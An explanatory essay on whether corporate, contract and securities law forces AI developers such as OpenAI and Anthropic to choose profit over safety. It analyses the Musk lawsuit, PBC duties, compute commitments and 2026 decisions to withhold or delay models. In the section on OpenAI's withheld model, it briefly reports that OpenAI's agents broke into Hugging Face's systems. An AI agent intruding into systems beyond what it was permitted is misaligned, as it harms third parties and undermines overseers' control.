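Musk's lawsuit could have settled whether a private person can hold an AI developer to its mission. Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman, accusing them of unjustly enriching themselves and of breaching a charitable trust, which means using money given for a charitable purpose on something else. He accused Microsoft of helping. He sought $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge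 & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk had three years to bring the charitable trust claim and two to bring the unjust enrichment claim, which made the cutoff dates August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The jury found that any harm to him came before those dates. Musk had testified that he understood what was happening only in 2023.

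Musk complained afterward that nobody had ruled on the merits, and he was right. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the jurors did not reach the question of Microsoft's role. Musk promised to appeal, but the judge suggested that he would struggle because the timing was a question of fact and the jury had plenty of evidence for its answer (Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026)). The appeal that International Business Times described in July was in a separate case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets.

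The verdict shows that a mission is hard to enforce in practice when a company drifts from it in small steps. A plaintiff has no obvious moment to sue, and the deadline may have passed by the time the change is unmistakable. Even a win for Musk would have been of limited use elsewhere, because he sued as a donor under charity law, and Anthropic, for example, has never been a charity.

### xAI gives up its status

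Musk also made a legal commitment to the public when he incorporated his own company, xAI, as a Nevada benefit corporation in March 2023. This is the state's counterpart to a PBC, and it must aim for a positive effect on society and the environment as a whole. xAI had dropped the status by 9 May 2024, according to state records that CNBC reported on in August 2025. Musk had filed his first suit against OpenAI in a California court in February 2024.

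xAI announced neither the change nor a reason for it, and some outsiders missed it. When the company raised $5 billion later in 2024, the law firm Farrell Fritz still called it a benefit corporation and warned investors about the form's risks, in *From Algorithms to Altruism*.

Whatever the reason was, the law did not force xAI to leave. It didn't force the company to put shareholders first afterward, either. Section 78.138 of Nevada's corporation statute lets the directors of any corporation consider employees, customers and the community, and they need not treat any one group's interests as the dominant factor. xAI's directors went from having to consider the public to being allowed to. (xAI has since become part of SpaceX.)

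### The terms that founders can choose

In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Gad Weiss, a fellow at NYU School of Law, divides a startup's choices about its structure into three areas: who controls the company, who gets the profits, and which legal form it takes. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave a lot of control to outsiders who were supposed to protect the public. OpenAI also capped its investors' profits until 2025, and both companies avoided the conventional corporate form.

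Weiss doubts that these choices protect the public much. Outsiders with formal control still depend on whoever supplies the money and computing power, and they often know less about the technology than the founders do. Profit caps have little effect on large technology companies that invest to get early access to a start-up's models. Caps can also make investors less patient. Suppose a cautious strategy has an even chance of returning 200 times an investor's money or nothing, while a quick launch is sure to return 60 times. The cautious strategy returns 100 times the investment on average, but a cap of 100 times lowers that average to 50, so a capped investor would prefer the quick launch.

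Weiss is also skeptical that founders need a special legal form to protect cautious directors from shareholders. A conventional board can usually defend caution as Board A did, and start-up investors rarely sue, because they care about their reputation with other founders. A conventional start-up that wants more protection can have its investors sign covenants not to sue, which courts have tested, so it can loosen the usual rules without becoming a PBC.

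Weiss warns that unusual terms may put off investors and employees whom a start-up needs, and thinks most AI start-ups could not realistically adopt the structures that OpenAI and Anthropic chose. But founders who choose ordinary terms for this commercial reason have still made a choice.

### Could the company have adopted different rules?

The claim that the law left no choice has a fourth premise, that the company could not have adopted different rules. OpenAI's history nearly refutes this. OpenAI raised money for years under a contract that put the mission ahead of profit in everything, and its current charter still puts the mission first on safety.

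The premise is a little stronger for a board that faces an immediate decision. Directors cannot amend the charter by themselves, because amendments need shareholders' approval, and at OpenAI some also need the Foundation's. If the board of a conventional AI company must decide next week whether to launch a model, it has to work with the existing charter. It could truthfully say that it had no time to change the rules, although the company would have had years to do so.

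A company's early choices can also limit its later ones. Fried told *Fortune* that Anthropic's founders could have picked any structure they wanted, whereas OpenAI, which started as a nonprofit, was never free to design its for-profit arm from scratch. OpenAI did face legal limits, but they pushed it away from profit. Its investors wanted a more conventional company, but two attorneys general used their power over charities to keep the nonprofit in control and get shareholders' interests out of safety decisions.

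*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Alphabet, a conventional corporation, and argues that all three resolve conflicts in favor of money. That seems too sweeping, given that Kolter's committee got models delayed. But if Lévesque is right, the finding weakens the case for blaming corporate law, because companies under three different sets of rules would be making the same choice.

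## Do contracts, votes or securities law remove the freedom that corporate law leaves?

Other parts of the law besides directors' duties also put pressure on a board. A company must keep its contracts, its shareholders can vote, and once its shares trade publicly it must not mislead the people who buy them. An executive who says "the law forces us" may be thinking of any of these, but none of them is a duty to maximize profit.

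### Money that comes with conditions

If OpenAI had not restructured, $6.6 billion of its funding would have become debt, and it could also have lost part of a second funding round. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that led that $40 billion round in 2025, could have cut its commitment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

On the published terms, neither condition obliged OpenAI to restructure. If it had refused, it would have had debts to repay and up to $20 billion less to spend, which gave it a strong reason to agree but not a legal duty to do so. The conditions were also much narrower than a demand for profit. OpenAI became a PBC under a nonprofit's control, with a charter that keeps shareholders' interests out of safety decisions, and SoftBank still paid in full.

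Investors also bargain for *consent rights*, which let them block particular steps, such as selling the company or issuing shares that rank ahead of theirs. Because of earlier deals between the two companies, OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure. Microsoft got a stake in the new company and a promise from OpenAI to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

An investor with a veto can block a decision more easily than force one. An investor who can block new borrowing cannot order a company to launch a model, though it could refuse to approve a loan until the board agreed to launch. Delaware used to restrict such contracts more tightly. In *Moelis* (2024), Vice Chancellor Laster struck down an agreement that required an investment bank's board to get the founder's approval for almost every important decision. Within months, the legislature changed the statute to allow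 such agreements, so a company can now give up by contract much of the freedom that corporate law leaves its board.

Most of these vetoes end when a company lists its shares, because investors' preferred stock normally converts into common stock. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom were among the business partners in the $26 billion private placement that accompanied Anthropic's listing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Such partners mainly hold non-voting Class N stock, which generally becomes voting stock only when they sell it to an outsider. Their influence comes from Anthropic's purchase commitments.

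### Computing power that Anthropic must pay for

Observer reports that Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments had grown from $895 billion to $900.9 billion by 10 November 2026. The company expects it might pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under arrangements with no fixed amount, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

Some of these commitments are much firmer than others. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as they deliver it, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Its contract with SpaceX was far looser, though InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude* values it at up to $45 billion. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), set the price at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 but let either side leave on 90 days'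 notice. On the May 2026 terms, Anthropic could have left after paying for about three more months, or $3.75 billion.

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters figure that Anthropic could not cancel, or had to pay regardless of use, about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion in computing commitments. A court would enforce these contracts, but it would also enforce them against a charity that had signed them, so the duty to pay does not come from shareholder primacy.

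Anthropic has committed to buying billions of dollars of computing capacity, but most of its customers have made no matching commitment to buy from Anthropic. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use, and that many can cut back with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly in order to generate the cash flows necessary" to meet its commitments. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace.

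Anthropic took on the payments because it wanted to grow, and it could have ordered less or insisted on more rights to cancel. Buying capacity at short notice has its own cost. Anthropic went from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter to a loss in the third, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the change to capacity bought this way.

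### Postponing a model while the bills arrive

Suppose the PBC whose safety staff want three more months of testing has contracted to pay $500 million a month for computing power, whether it uses the power or not. Its other costs are $200 million a month. Its existing products bring in $650 million a month, and the new model would add $100 million.

| Over three months | Launch now | Postpone |
| --- | --- | --- |
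| Revenue | $2.25 billion | $1.95 billion |
| Payments for computing power | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Other costs | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Change in cash | +$150 million | −$150 million |

The law requires the company to pay the $1.5 billion. If it misses a payment, the supplier can sue, and the contract will probably let the supplier cut off service. But the law does not require the company to release the model. A contract could include a promise to launch by a certain date, but a supplier who gets paid either way has little reason to ask for one. If the company broke such a promise, a court would normally award damages rather than order a launch.

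The delay costs $300 million. The company owes the $1.5 billion in upcoming bills whether it waits or not, though an executive might argue that those bills mean it can't afford to wait. The directors should consider the payments and the cash available, partly because a board that ignored them might not count as informed. If they do, and have no conflict of interest, the safe harbor should protect a decision to postpone.

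The bills matter more when cash is short. A company that starts with $2 billion ends the three months with $1.85 billion and can carry on. One that starts with $100 million runs out after two months and is $50 million short in the third. It would need a lender, a new investor or a supplier willing to wait for payment, and might have to accept terms as harsh as MPower's. Its directors would still have a choice, though a much harder one, and could reasonably decide that an early launch would do less harm than collapse.

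Anthropic made a similar choice on 30 November 2026, 11 days after its listing. It announced that it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with progress on safety by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, and Dario Amodei called the delays "costly," according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

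Anthropic was far from running out of money. Mowshowitz put its funds at $131 billion in October, before the listing brought in more. Six weeks of revenue at the third-quarter pace is about $7.8 billion ($17.0 billion × 6 ÷ 13), so the company could have paid its bills even if every customer had stopped buying throughout the delay. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic made another commercial sacrifice by choosing not to build image and video generators, so that it could use its computing power for research and safety.

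Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is skeptical about the delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and because the company had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the models it was about to sell, on 9 November. The objection is fair, and most of the revenue lost by starting training late would be lost much later, when the finished model would have gone on sale. The episode shows that Anthropic's contracts allowed a six-week delay, but it is weak evidence that they would allow a delay of a year, especially once the larger payments begin.

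### When a company cannot pay

In *Gheewalla* (2007), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors of a solvent company owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders, not its creditors, even when the company is close to insolvency. Once the company is insolvent, creditors can bring derivative suits, because they now stand to gain or lose from what the directors do with the remaining assets. They still can't sue the directors directly for breach of fiduciary duty.

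Even then, directors may keep the business going and take risks in the hope of recovery, as Laster explained in *Quadrant v. Vertin* (2015). A PBC's creditors would have trouble suing over the balancing requirement, because section 367 reserves those suits for people who own enough stock. They would have to sue over something else, such as disloyalty by the directors.

When a company files for bankruptcy, suppliers generally have to stop collecting old debts, and the company can ask the judge to let it abandon expensive contracts. If the judge agrees, the supplier is left with a claim for damages that it may never fully collect. In return, whoever runs the company must preserve its value for creditors, and the judge can put a trustee in charge. Bankruptcy is probably the closest the law comes to making an AI company put money first. It is unclear how a judge would treat a valuable model that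 its developer thought unsafe to release. Creditors could press for its sale to a buyer with no public benefit in its charter.

### Votes, and staff who own shares

Shareholders can replace directors without proving a breach of duty, but outside investors lack the votes to do so at Anthropic or OpenAI. Law360 reports that Anthropic warned its outside investors that replacing directors and managers may be hard.

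Voting control protects a board from shareholders whether the board is cautious or careless. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and for years the company resisted shareholder activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times.

Employees who own stock can bring back some of the pressure for profit that founder and trust control keeps out. NPR puts the holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at about $232 billion, or roughly $44 million each on average. About 96% of them hold more than $1 million of stock and some 600 hold more than $100 million, according to 24 Chasa's *5100 служители на Anthropic станаха милионери след борсовия дебют на компанията* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper report that draws on CNN. If postponing a model lowers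 the share price by 10%, an employee with $10 million of stock loses $1 million on paper.

Their special Class E stock votes only on limited matters, but employees can also threaten to leave. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees did so in 2023, which helped to reverse the firing of Sam Altman. They had been expecting to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and his removal put that sale in doubt. Money was not the only motive, since many also admired Altman and thought the board had explained its decision badly.

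Employees can also push toward caution. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in the months before its listing, and that a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke at a protest outside its headquarters that day. Staff who are already rich can afford to quit on principle. The founders have pledged 80% of their Anthropic stock to charity, which weakens their personal motive to favor the share price, though their chosen causes would still gain from a higher price.

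Roberto Tallarita of Harvard told NPR that the share price will react when a safety decision hurts profits, and that investors will then press the company. But Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on 30 November, the day it announced its delay. Tech Trenches points out that the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay, but they evidently did not punish it.

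### What a listed company tells investors

Securities law prohibits companies from misleading investors but doesn't require them to maximize profit. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company that sells shares to the public is liable if its registration statement contained an important falsehood or was misleading because of an omission, even if nobody meant to deceive. For later statements, investors usually rely on an anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5. They have to prove that the company misled them deliberately or recklessly and that this caused their loss.

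A PBC can therefore tell investors that it may give up profit for its mission, and then do so. Anthropic's prospectus has 93 pages of risk factors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. They include the warnings about the company's structure, which would make it harder for an investor to claim that a costly delay was a surprise. The price investors paid should also have reflected the risk.

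A warning protects a company less if the event has already happened. Facebook told investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data, although the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica already had. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers California let shareholders sue over that warning, and the US Supreme Court later dismissed Facebook's appeal without deciding it. Anthropic avoided this mistake in at least one case, when it decided to delay training a new model by more than a month. Tech Trenches found that the October prospectus had already disclosed that decision, so people who bought shares in November could have read about it first.

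Promises about safety carry the opposite risk. After the Upper Big Branch explosion, Massey's investors brought a separate federal suit accusing the company of misleading them about its safety record. A judge let the case proceed in 2012, and the company that had bought Massey later settled it for $265 million. The investors had to show only that Massey had misled them about how safe its mines were, not that it owed them safe mines. A similar suit against Anthropic would not need to meet section 367's $2 million threshold, and any damages would go to the investors, not to the company or to people hurt by a model.

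No such suit over Anthropic's listing appears to have become public by early December 2026. Buyers in the offering would have little to claim for now. Section 11 generally compensates them for a fall below the price they paid, and AWP's *Anthropic auf Rekordhoch* reports that the shares briefly dropped below $74 in late November but had risen well above the $83 offer price by early December.

Courts usually dismiss complaints about vague statements, such as a company's claim to care deeply about safety, but take complaints about specific statements more seriously. Anthropic has said that it will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. If it later falsely told investors that it had kept to this rule, they would have a specific statement to sue over, provided that the truth then hurt the share price.

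Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it could not assure investors it would achieve its purpose, as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) points out. Amodei was less cautious on the day of the listing, when he promised that the company would take as long as it needed to be confident its systems were safe and would "not bend to either business nor political pressure." A court might dismiss that promise as too general, but investors' lawyers would probably quote it if Anthropic ever rushed out a model against its own staff's advice.

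## Do claims that the law left no choice survive?

The best-known person to say that the law makes AI companies pursue profit is Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In a podcast from 16 June 2025, he said of big companies that "they're legally required to try and maximize profits" (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). Later he said they would do whatever it took to make more money because "they're legally obliged to do that." The host, Steven Bartlett, replied, "So we almost can't blame the company, can we?" Hinton didn't answer directly. He said capitalism had produced a lot of good things but needed strong regulation.

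Hinton was a little more careful a year later. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on corporate responsibility*, he says that, "as I understand it," the companies have a legal duty to try to maximize profits for shareholders, but no legal duty to avoid wiping out humanity. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, dates that interview to the first week of June 2026. Hinton was now talking about publicly listed companies. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed its shares then, so the remark fits Alphabet and Meta much better.

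### Who else says so

Most other versions of the claim are about conventional corporations. Fast Company's *Don't be fooled by AI companies' 'ethics washing'* says today's dominant corporate forms "legally require directors and senior managers to prioritize short-term profits." That is wrong for Delaware, where the court in the Time case found no duty to maximize value in the short term, even during a takeover fight. Farrell Fritz, the law firm that warned xAI's investors about benefit corporations, wrote that traditional boards "must focus exclusively on stockholder value." This is closer, but "exclusively" is too strong because directors may also help other people when shareholders benefit too.

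People make the claim less often about PBCs. TIME came close in May 2024, when it wrote that Anthropic's board had "a fiduciary obligation to increase profits for shareholders" along with legal room to follow a mission. Section 365(a) imposes a weaker obligation, requiring the board to balance shareholders' interests against others. In the same article, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, explained why the public couldn't sue the directors for neglecting the mission, saying that PBC status gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate." A board with that flexibility can't plausibly say the law forced it to choose profit.

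OpenAI's critics mostly complained of the opposite, that the law would leave directors too much freedom. Dorff and Whitmer (2025) warned in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* that Delaware law "permits a PBC's board to choose profit over purpose." They are right that the law permits this choice, so a company that makes it cannot claim the law left it no alternative.

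Travis Borden advises companies with a social purpose. In Business Insider's *OpenAI will need to prove it's in the public's best interest*, he said in October 2024 that if a conventional company's share price lags, activist investors can take a board seat, threaten lawsuits and "force the company to do really profit maximizing things." This pressure can work without a winning legal case, because directors may give in just to end the dispute.

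### What AI companies blame instead

AI companies' leaders tend to blame competition rather than the law. Meta's directors came closest to claiming a legal duty, in the lawsuit brought by James McRitchie, but they were defending the company's social networks.

In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition on slowing AI development. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reports that they acknowledged no lab could realistically slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure." Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. NPR reports that he later called the rivalry between developers a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and said it was bad.

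Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, likewise warned that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom, though he said Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit." In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, he wrote that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and by the societies that govern it, which implies that he did not think the law had already made those choices.

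The need for money is the other common explanation. Daniel Colson, who ran a research group called the AI Policy Institute, predicted to TIME in 2024 that Anthropic's directors would feel their fiduciary responsibility when the company needed more capital and had to consider a big technology company's terms. Colson mentioned a legal duty, but the pressure in his scenario comes mostly from the shortage of money. OpenAI's directors faced the same shortage in 2019, when they ran a nonprofit with no shareholders.

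*Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will drift toward profit even if they keep shareholders under control. It attributes the drift to "superstakeholders," people and companies with a large stake in a start-up's future profits. This explanation doesn't depend on a legal duty to maximize profit either.

Axios calls the competition between labs a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by acting selfishly, although both would gain by cooperating. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to slow down or race, and the first one's profits depend on both decisions:

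| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First developer slows down | $6 billion | $1 billion |
| First developer races | $8 billion | $3 billion |

The first developer earns $2 billion more by racing, whatever the rival does. If the rival's profits follow the same pattern, two boards that care only about profit will both choose to race, and each company will earn $3 billion instead of the $6 billion it could have earned if both had slowed down.

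Corporate law matters here because it affects which goals a board may pursue. Suppose the rival is racing, and the first developer would cut the expected harm to the public from $10 billion to $6 billion by slowing down alone. A conventional board that expects the company to lose nothing from this harm can't treat the $4 billion reduction as a goal in itself, but a PBC's board can, and may decide that it is worth $2 billion of lost profit.

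But if the rival would do most of the damage anyway, slowing down alone might cut the harm only to $9 billion. The PBC's board would then have a good reason to race, and so would a charity's board. AI companies say roughly this about their own position. They could be wrong about how little slowing down alone would help, but that is a disagreement about AI and their rivals, and nobody can settle it by reading the corporation statute.

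### Testing the strongest version

Hinton's claim is most convincing for a conventional company that can't profit from caution. For example, a listed developer might have a finished model that would earn it $5 billion. Its directors think the model will hurt strangers who could never trace the harm back to the company. They expect no lawsuits, new regulations or lost customers, and they are sure that other companies will soon sell something similar. In their position, Board A, which delayed its model for commercial reasons, would have no such reason to record in its minutes.

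The claim that the law left this company no choice needs four premises. The table compares it with a PBC in the same position.

| Premise | Conventional developer | PBC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The directors had to put shareholders' financial interests first | True, over the long term | False; they had to balance three interests |
| Holding the model back would have breached that duty | True on these facts, but rarely in practice | False, unless they gave shareholders' interests no weight |
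| Someone could have enforced the duty in court | Possible but unlikely | Very unlikely |
| The company could not have adopted different rules | False, except for an urgent decision | False; it already had |

The conventional company's directors would have a legal problem. Their duty is to seek long-term value for shareholders, and they honestly believe that holding the model back would produce none. Under the law as Strine describes it, they should launch the model.

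A shareholder would still struggle to force the directors to launch the product. As in *Shlensky*, the judge could supply a business reason for the directors' decision, such as the obvious risk of being sued over the model. To win, the shareholder would need proof of what the directors privately believed, such as minutes like Board B's. *eBay v. Newmark* would help the shareholder argue that the directors had the wrong purpose, but it would not help persuade a judge to order a launch.

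The claim fails more clearly because the company could have changed its own rules. It could have become a PBC with the approval of its board and the holders of a majority of its shares. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so under Delaware's rules he could supply that majority by himself. If Meta's leaders feel that shareholder primacy stops them from being careful, they have had years to convert the company to a PBC.

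The hypothetical facts also strongly favor the claim, because in practice a model dangerous enough to worry directors will usually create some risk of lawsuits, regulation or lost business. Meta's agreement in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety gives any technology company's board a commercial reason to take harm to the public seriously. Directors with such a reason can hold a model back without breaching their duty, even at a conventional corporation.

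For a PBC, the claim is easy to refute. Its directors may withhold the same model because it would hurt strangers, and may say so, provided they consider the $5 billion first. After *Drakes Landing*, they don't have to make price their only aim even when selling the company. The law does require a PBC's board to give shareholders' interests some weight, but not to put them first.

OpenAI is further still from legal compulsion, because its charter forbids the board to consider shareholders' financial interests on safety and security issues.

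The claim that the law left no choice is strongest for the board of a conventional corporation that is selling the company for cash, or that has only days to decide about a model and no commercial reason for caution. The law does constrain the board in a cash sale. The second situation is probably much rarer than people assume.

### Refusing the Pentagon

Anthropic and OpenAI made several decisions in 2026 that show how much discretion they had. Anthropic's most public one was to refuse the Pentagon's terms in February. The company had entered the defense business in November 2024 through a partnership with the contractor Palantir, and in 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon then wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

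Dario Amodei explained why in a public statement on 26 February 2026. He wrote that current AI models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. Talks broke down, and the government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk to national security," as quoted by NPR.

The contract was worth about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, which Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) puts at nearly $4.6 billion. The designation was a much greater threat to the company because it gave other defense contractors a reason to stop using Claude. Anthropic sued the government, and its executives told the court the company could lose billions of dollars in revenue that year.

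A shareholder who disliked the decision would have struggled to challenge it. Anthropic had raised money that month at a valuation of $380 billion, so the 2% stake needed for a balancing suit was worth around $7.6 billion. The safe harbor would also have protected an informed and disinterested board.

A conventional board might have made the same decision and survived a lawsuit. It could have argued that an unreliable weapon would ruin the company's reputation, or that customers and staff would object to surveillance. Claude went to the top of Apple's chart of free apps within days of the breakdown, so the refusal seems to have attracted some customers as well as losing one. But Anthropic couldn't have counted on that beforehand, and a dispute with the US government is expensive.

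Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told NPR that Anthropic's earlier partnership with Palantir raised concerns too, and asked, "What part of that is AI for humanity?" Corporate law did not require Anthropic to enter the defense business or to refuse some of its terms; the company chose to do both.

### Holding back Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that only selected partners could use its new model, Claude Mythos. Anthropic's tests had shown that Mythos could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers. The company offered the partners up to $100 million of free use so that they could find flaws before criminals did.

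On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos with extra safeguards, to everyone, but kept Mythos restricted. It therefore gave up about two months of general sales, plus whatever people would have paid for unrestricted access to Mythos after that.

Holding back Mythos probably cost Anthropic less than it appears. The company was short of computing power for much of 2026 and later paid heavily for extra capacity at short notice, so it might have struggled to serve a large new model to everyone in April. According to Gadinis, Anthropic also believed it was ahead of its rivals, and a company in the lead loses fewer customers by waiting. And if criminals had used Mythos to attack banks or hospitals, Anthropic might have lost far more than two months' sales.

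Anthropic's directors could have given these commercial reasons at a conventional corporation. The Mythos case is therefore good evidence that a board does not have to sell whatever it can, but it does little to show that Anthropic's legal form affected the decision. A PBC's board would need its extra freedom if it had no commercial reason to withhold a model but still thought the model too dangerous to sell.

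### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more powerful. The first version, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

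Anthropic's explanation was about competition. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, said it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone if its competitors were racing ahead. This resembles the case in which slowing down alone cuts the expected harm only from $10 billion to $9 billion.

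The change cost Anthropic no revenue and removed a rule that might have cost it a lot, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how much the directors worried about safety and how much about falling behind. A shareholder who thought the directors had put profit first would have faced the same 2% threshold and safe harbor as one who objected to the Pentagon decision.

Anthropic's policy was never part of its charter. Its terms let the board change it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, without a shareholder vote. Section 365 neither stopped Anthropic from promising to pause nor required it to keep the promise. The founders could have made the commitment harder to drop by putting it in the charter, as OpenAI did with its safety clause.

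### "I don't have a brake pedal"

In June 2026, Jack Clark, another co-founder, and Marina Favaro, who leads Anthropic's research institute, wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI. On CNN, Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake, according to Quartz (2026). He was talking about the lack of any way to slow everyone down. The comparison would be wrong as a description of one company's legal position, because Anthropic's board could have stopped training a model whenever it liked.

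Amodei's September essay proposed three steps toward one, which Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* summarizes:

- Outside evaluators would get the same access to a developer's systems as its employees.
- Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits, with their governments' help where necessary.
- Democratic countries would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

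Anthropic committed to doing only the first of these unilaterally. Altman said OpenAI would also give evaluators access. Musk doubted that research would slow but said companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, which any of them could do without an agreement.

Mowshowitz read Anthropic's registration statement the same way in October, concluding that Anthropic would not limit the pace of frontier development on its own. He added that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it managed to use AI to keep improving its AI. If that business forecast is right, slowing down could be very expensive for shareholders, but a PBC's board could still choose to do it.

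A month later Anthropic slowed down alone by moving the start of training for its next model from November to January. Its leaders apparently never thought a short delay was impossible. They may still believe that a long one would let somebody less careful take the lead.

### OpenAI's withheld model

OpenAI decided on 28 September 2026 not to release its newest model. The Los Angeles Times says the model had done poorly in safety evaluations, and CNA refers to security concerns. Altman had already signaled that, because of growing safety risks, OpenAI would put off listing its shares, which would delay its access to public investors' money.

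The lost sales are hard to estimate from outside because they depend on how long OpenAI holds the model back and how many customers keep using an older one. Releasing a model that had just failed its safety tests could also have hurt the business. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer, and another incident would have given customers and regulators more reason for alarm.

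If the board made the decision, the safety clause in OpenAI's charter applied, and the directors would have taken a legal risk by releasing the model *because* of the money.

A few shareholders could have met the 2% threshold for a lawsuit. Microsoft, for example, owned about 27% of OpenAI when the company restructured. But if a shareholder had sued directors for neglecting profit on a safety question, the directors could have answered that the charter required it.

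### How much the decisions prove

Three of these episodes show that AI companies can turn down money in practice. Anthropic refused the Pentagon and restricted Mythos, and OpenAI withheld a model.

These decisions are weaker evidence about the law, because no court approved them and a decision can be unlawful even if it goes unpunished. The case that they were lawful rests on the statute, the companies' charters and the rulings on the business judgment rule.

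The companies may also have expected caution to be profitable. Amodei says Anthropic set out to make AI companies compete on safety. On that view, a refusal that costs money this year can be an investment in customers' trust that a conventional board could also have made. La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that Anthropic pledged at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund. That pledge is harder to explain as an investment in trust. At the closing price on the first day of trading, 5% of the company's outstanding shares was worth about $65 billion (0.05 × $1.3 trillion). But people who bought shares in the listing could have read about the pledge first and paid less because of it.

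Anthropic also made its decisions about the Pentagon, Mythos and the pause commitment before it had any public shareholders, and OpenAI still has none. Private investors knew a good deal about these companies' missions when they invested, and few had a big enough stake to sue. La Nación quotes Kreps as saying that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. She thinks competition from Chinese models with fewer restrictions might lead American companies to rethink theirs. That would be a harder test than a two-month delay by a company in the lead, though the pressure would again come from competitors.

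### The excuse from uncertain law

A company that claims the law left it no choice can best defend that claim by arguing that directors don't know in advance what a court will decide. They ask lawyers, who get much more blame for missing a risk than credit when a risk never materializes, so a lawyer may advise against something lawful.

Some evidence supports this argument. For 13 years, no court ruled on what Delaware's PBC statute meant for directors' duties. Etsy cited legal uncertainty when it decided not to convert, although pressure from investors probably mattered more. Farrell Fritz told prospective investors that a suit over the balancing requirement "could be costly and divert the attention of management," and that directors of traditional corporations don't face such suits. In the same note, the firm wrote that a traditional board must focus exclusively on shareholders. A director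 who read that advice might honestly believe that the law had ruled out a delay.

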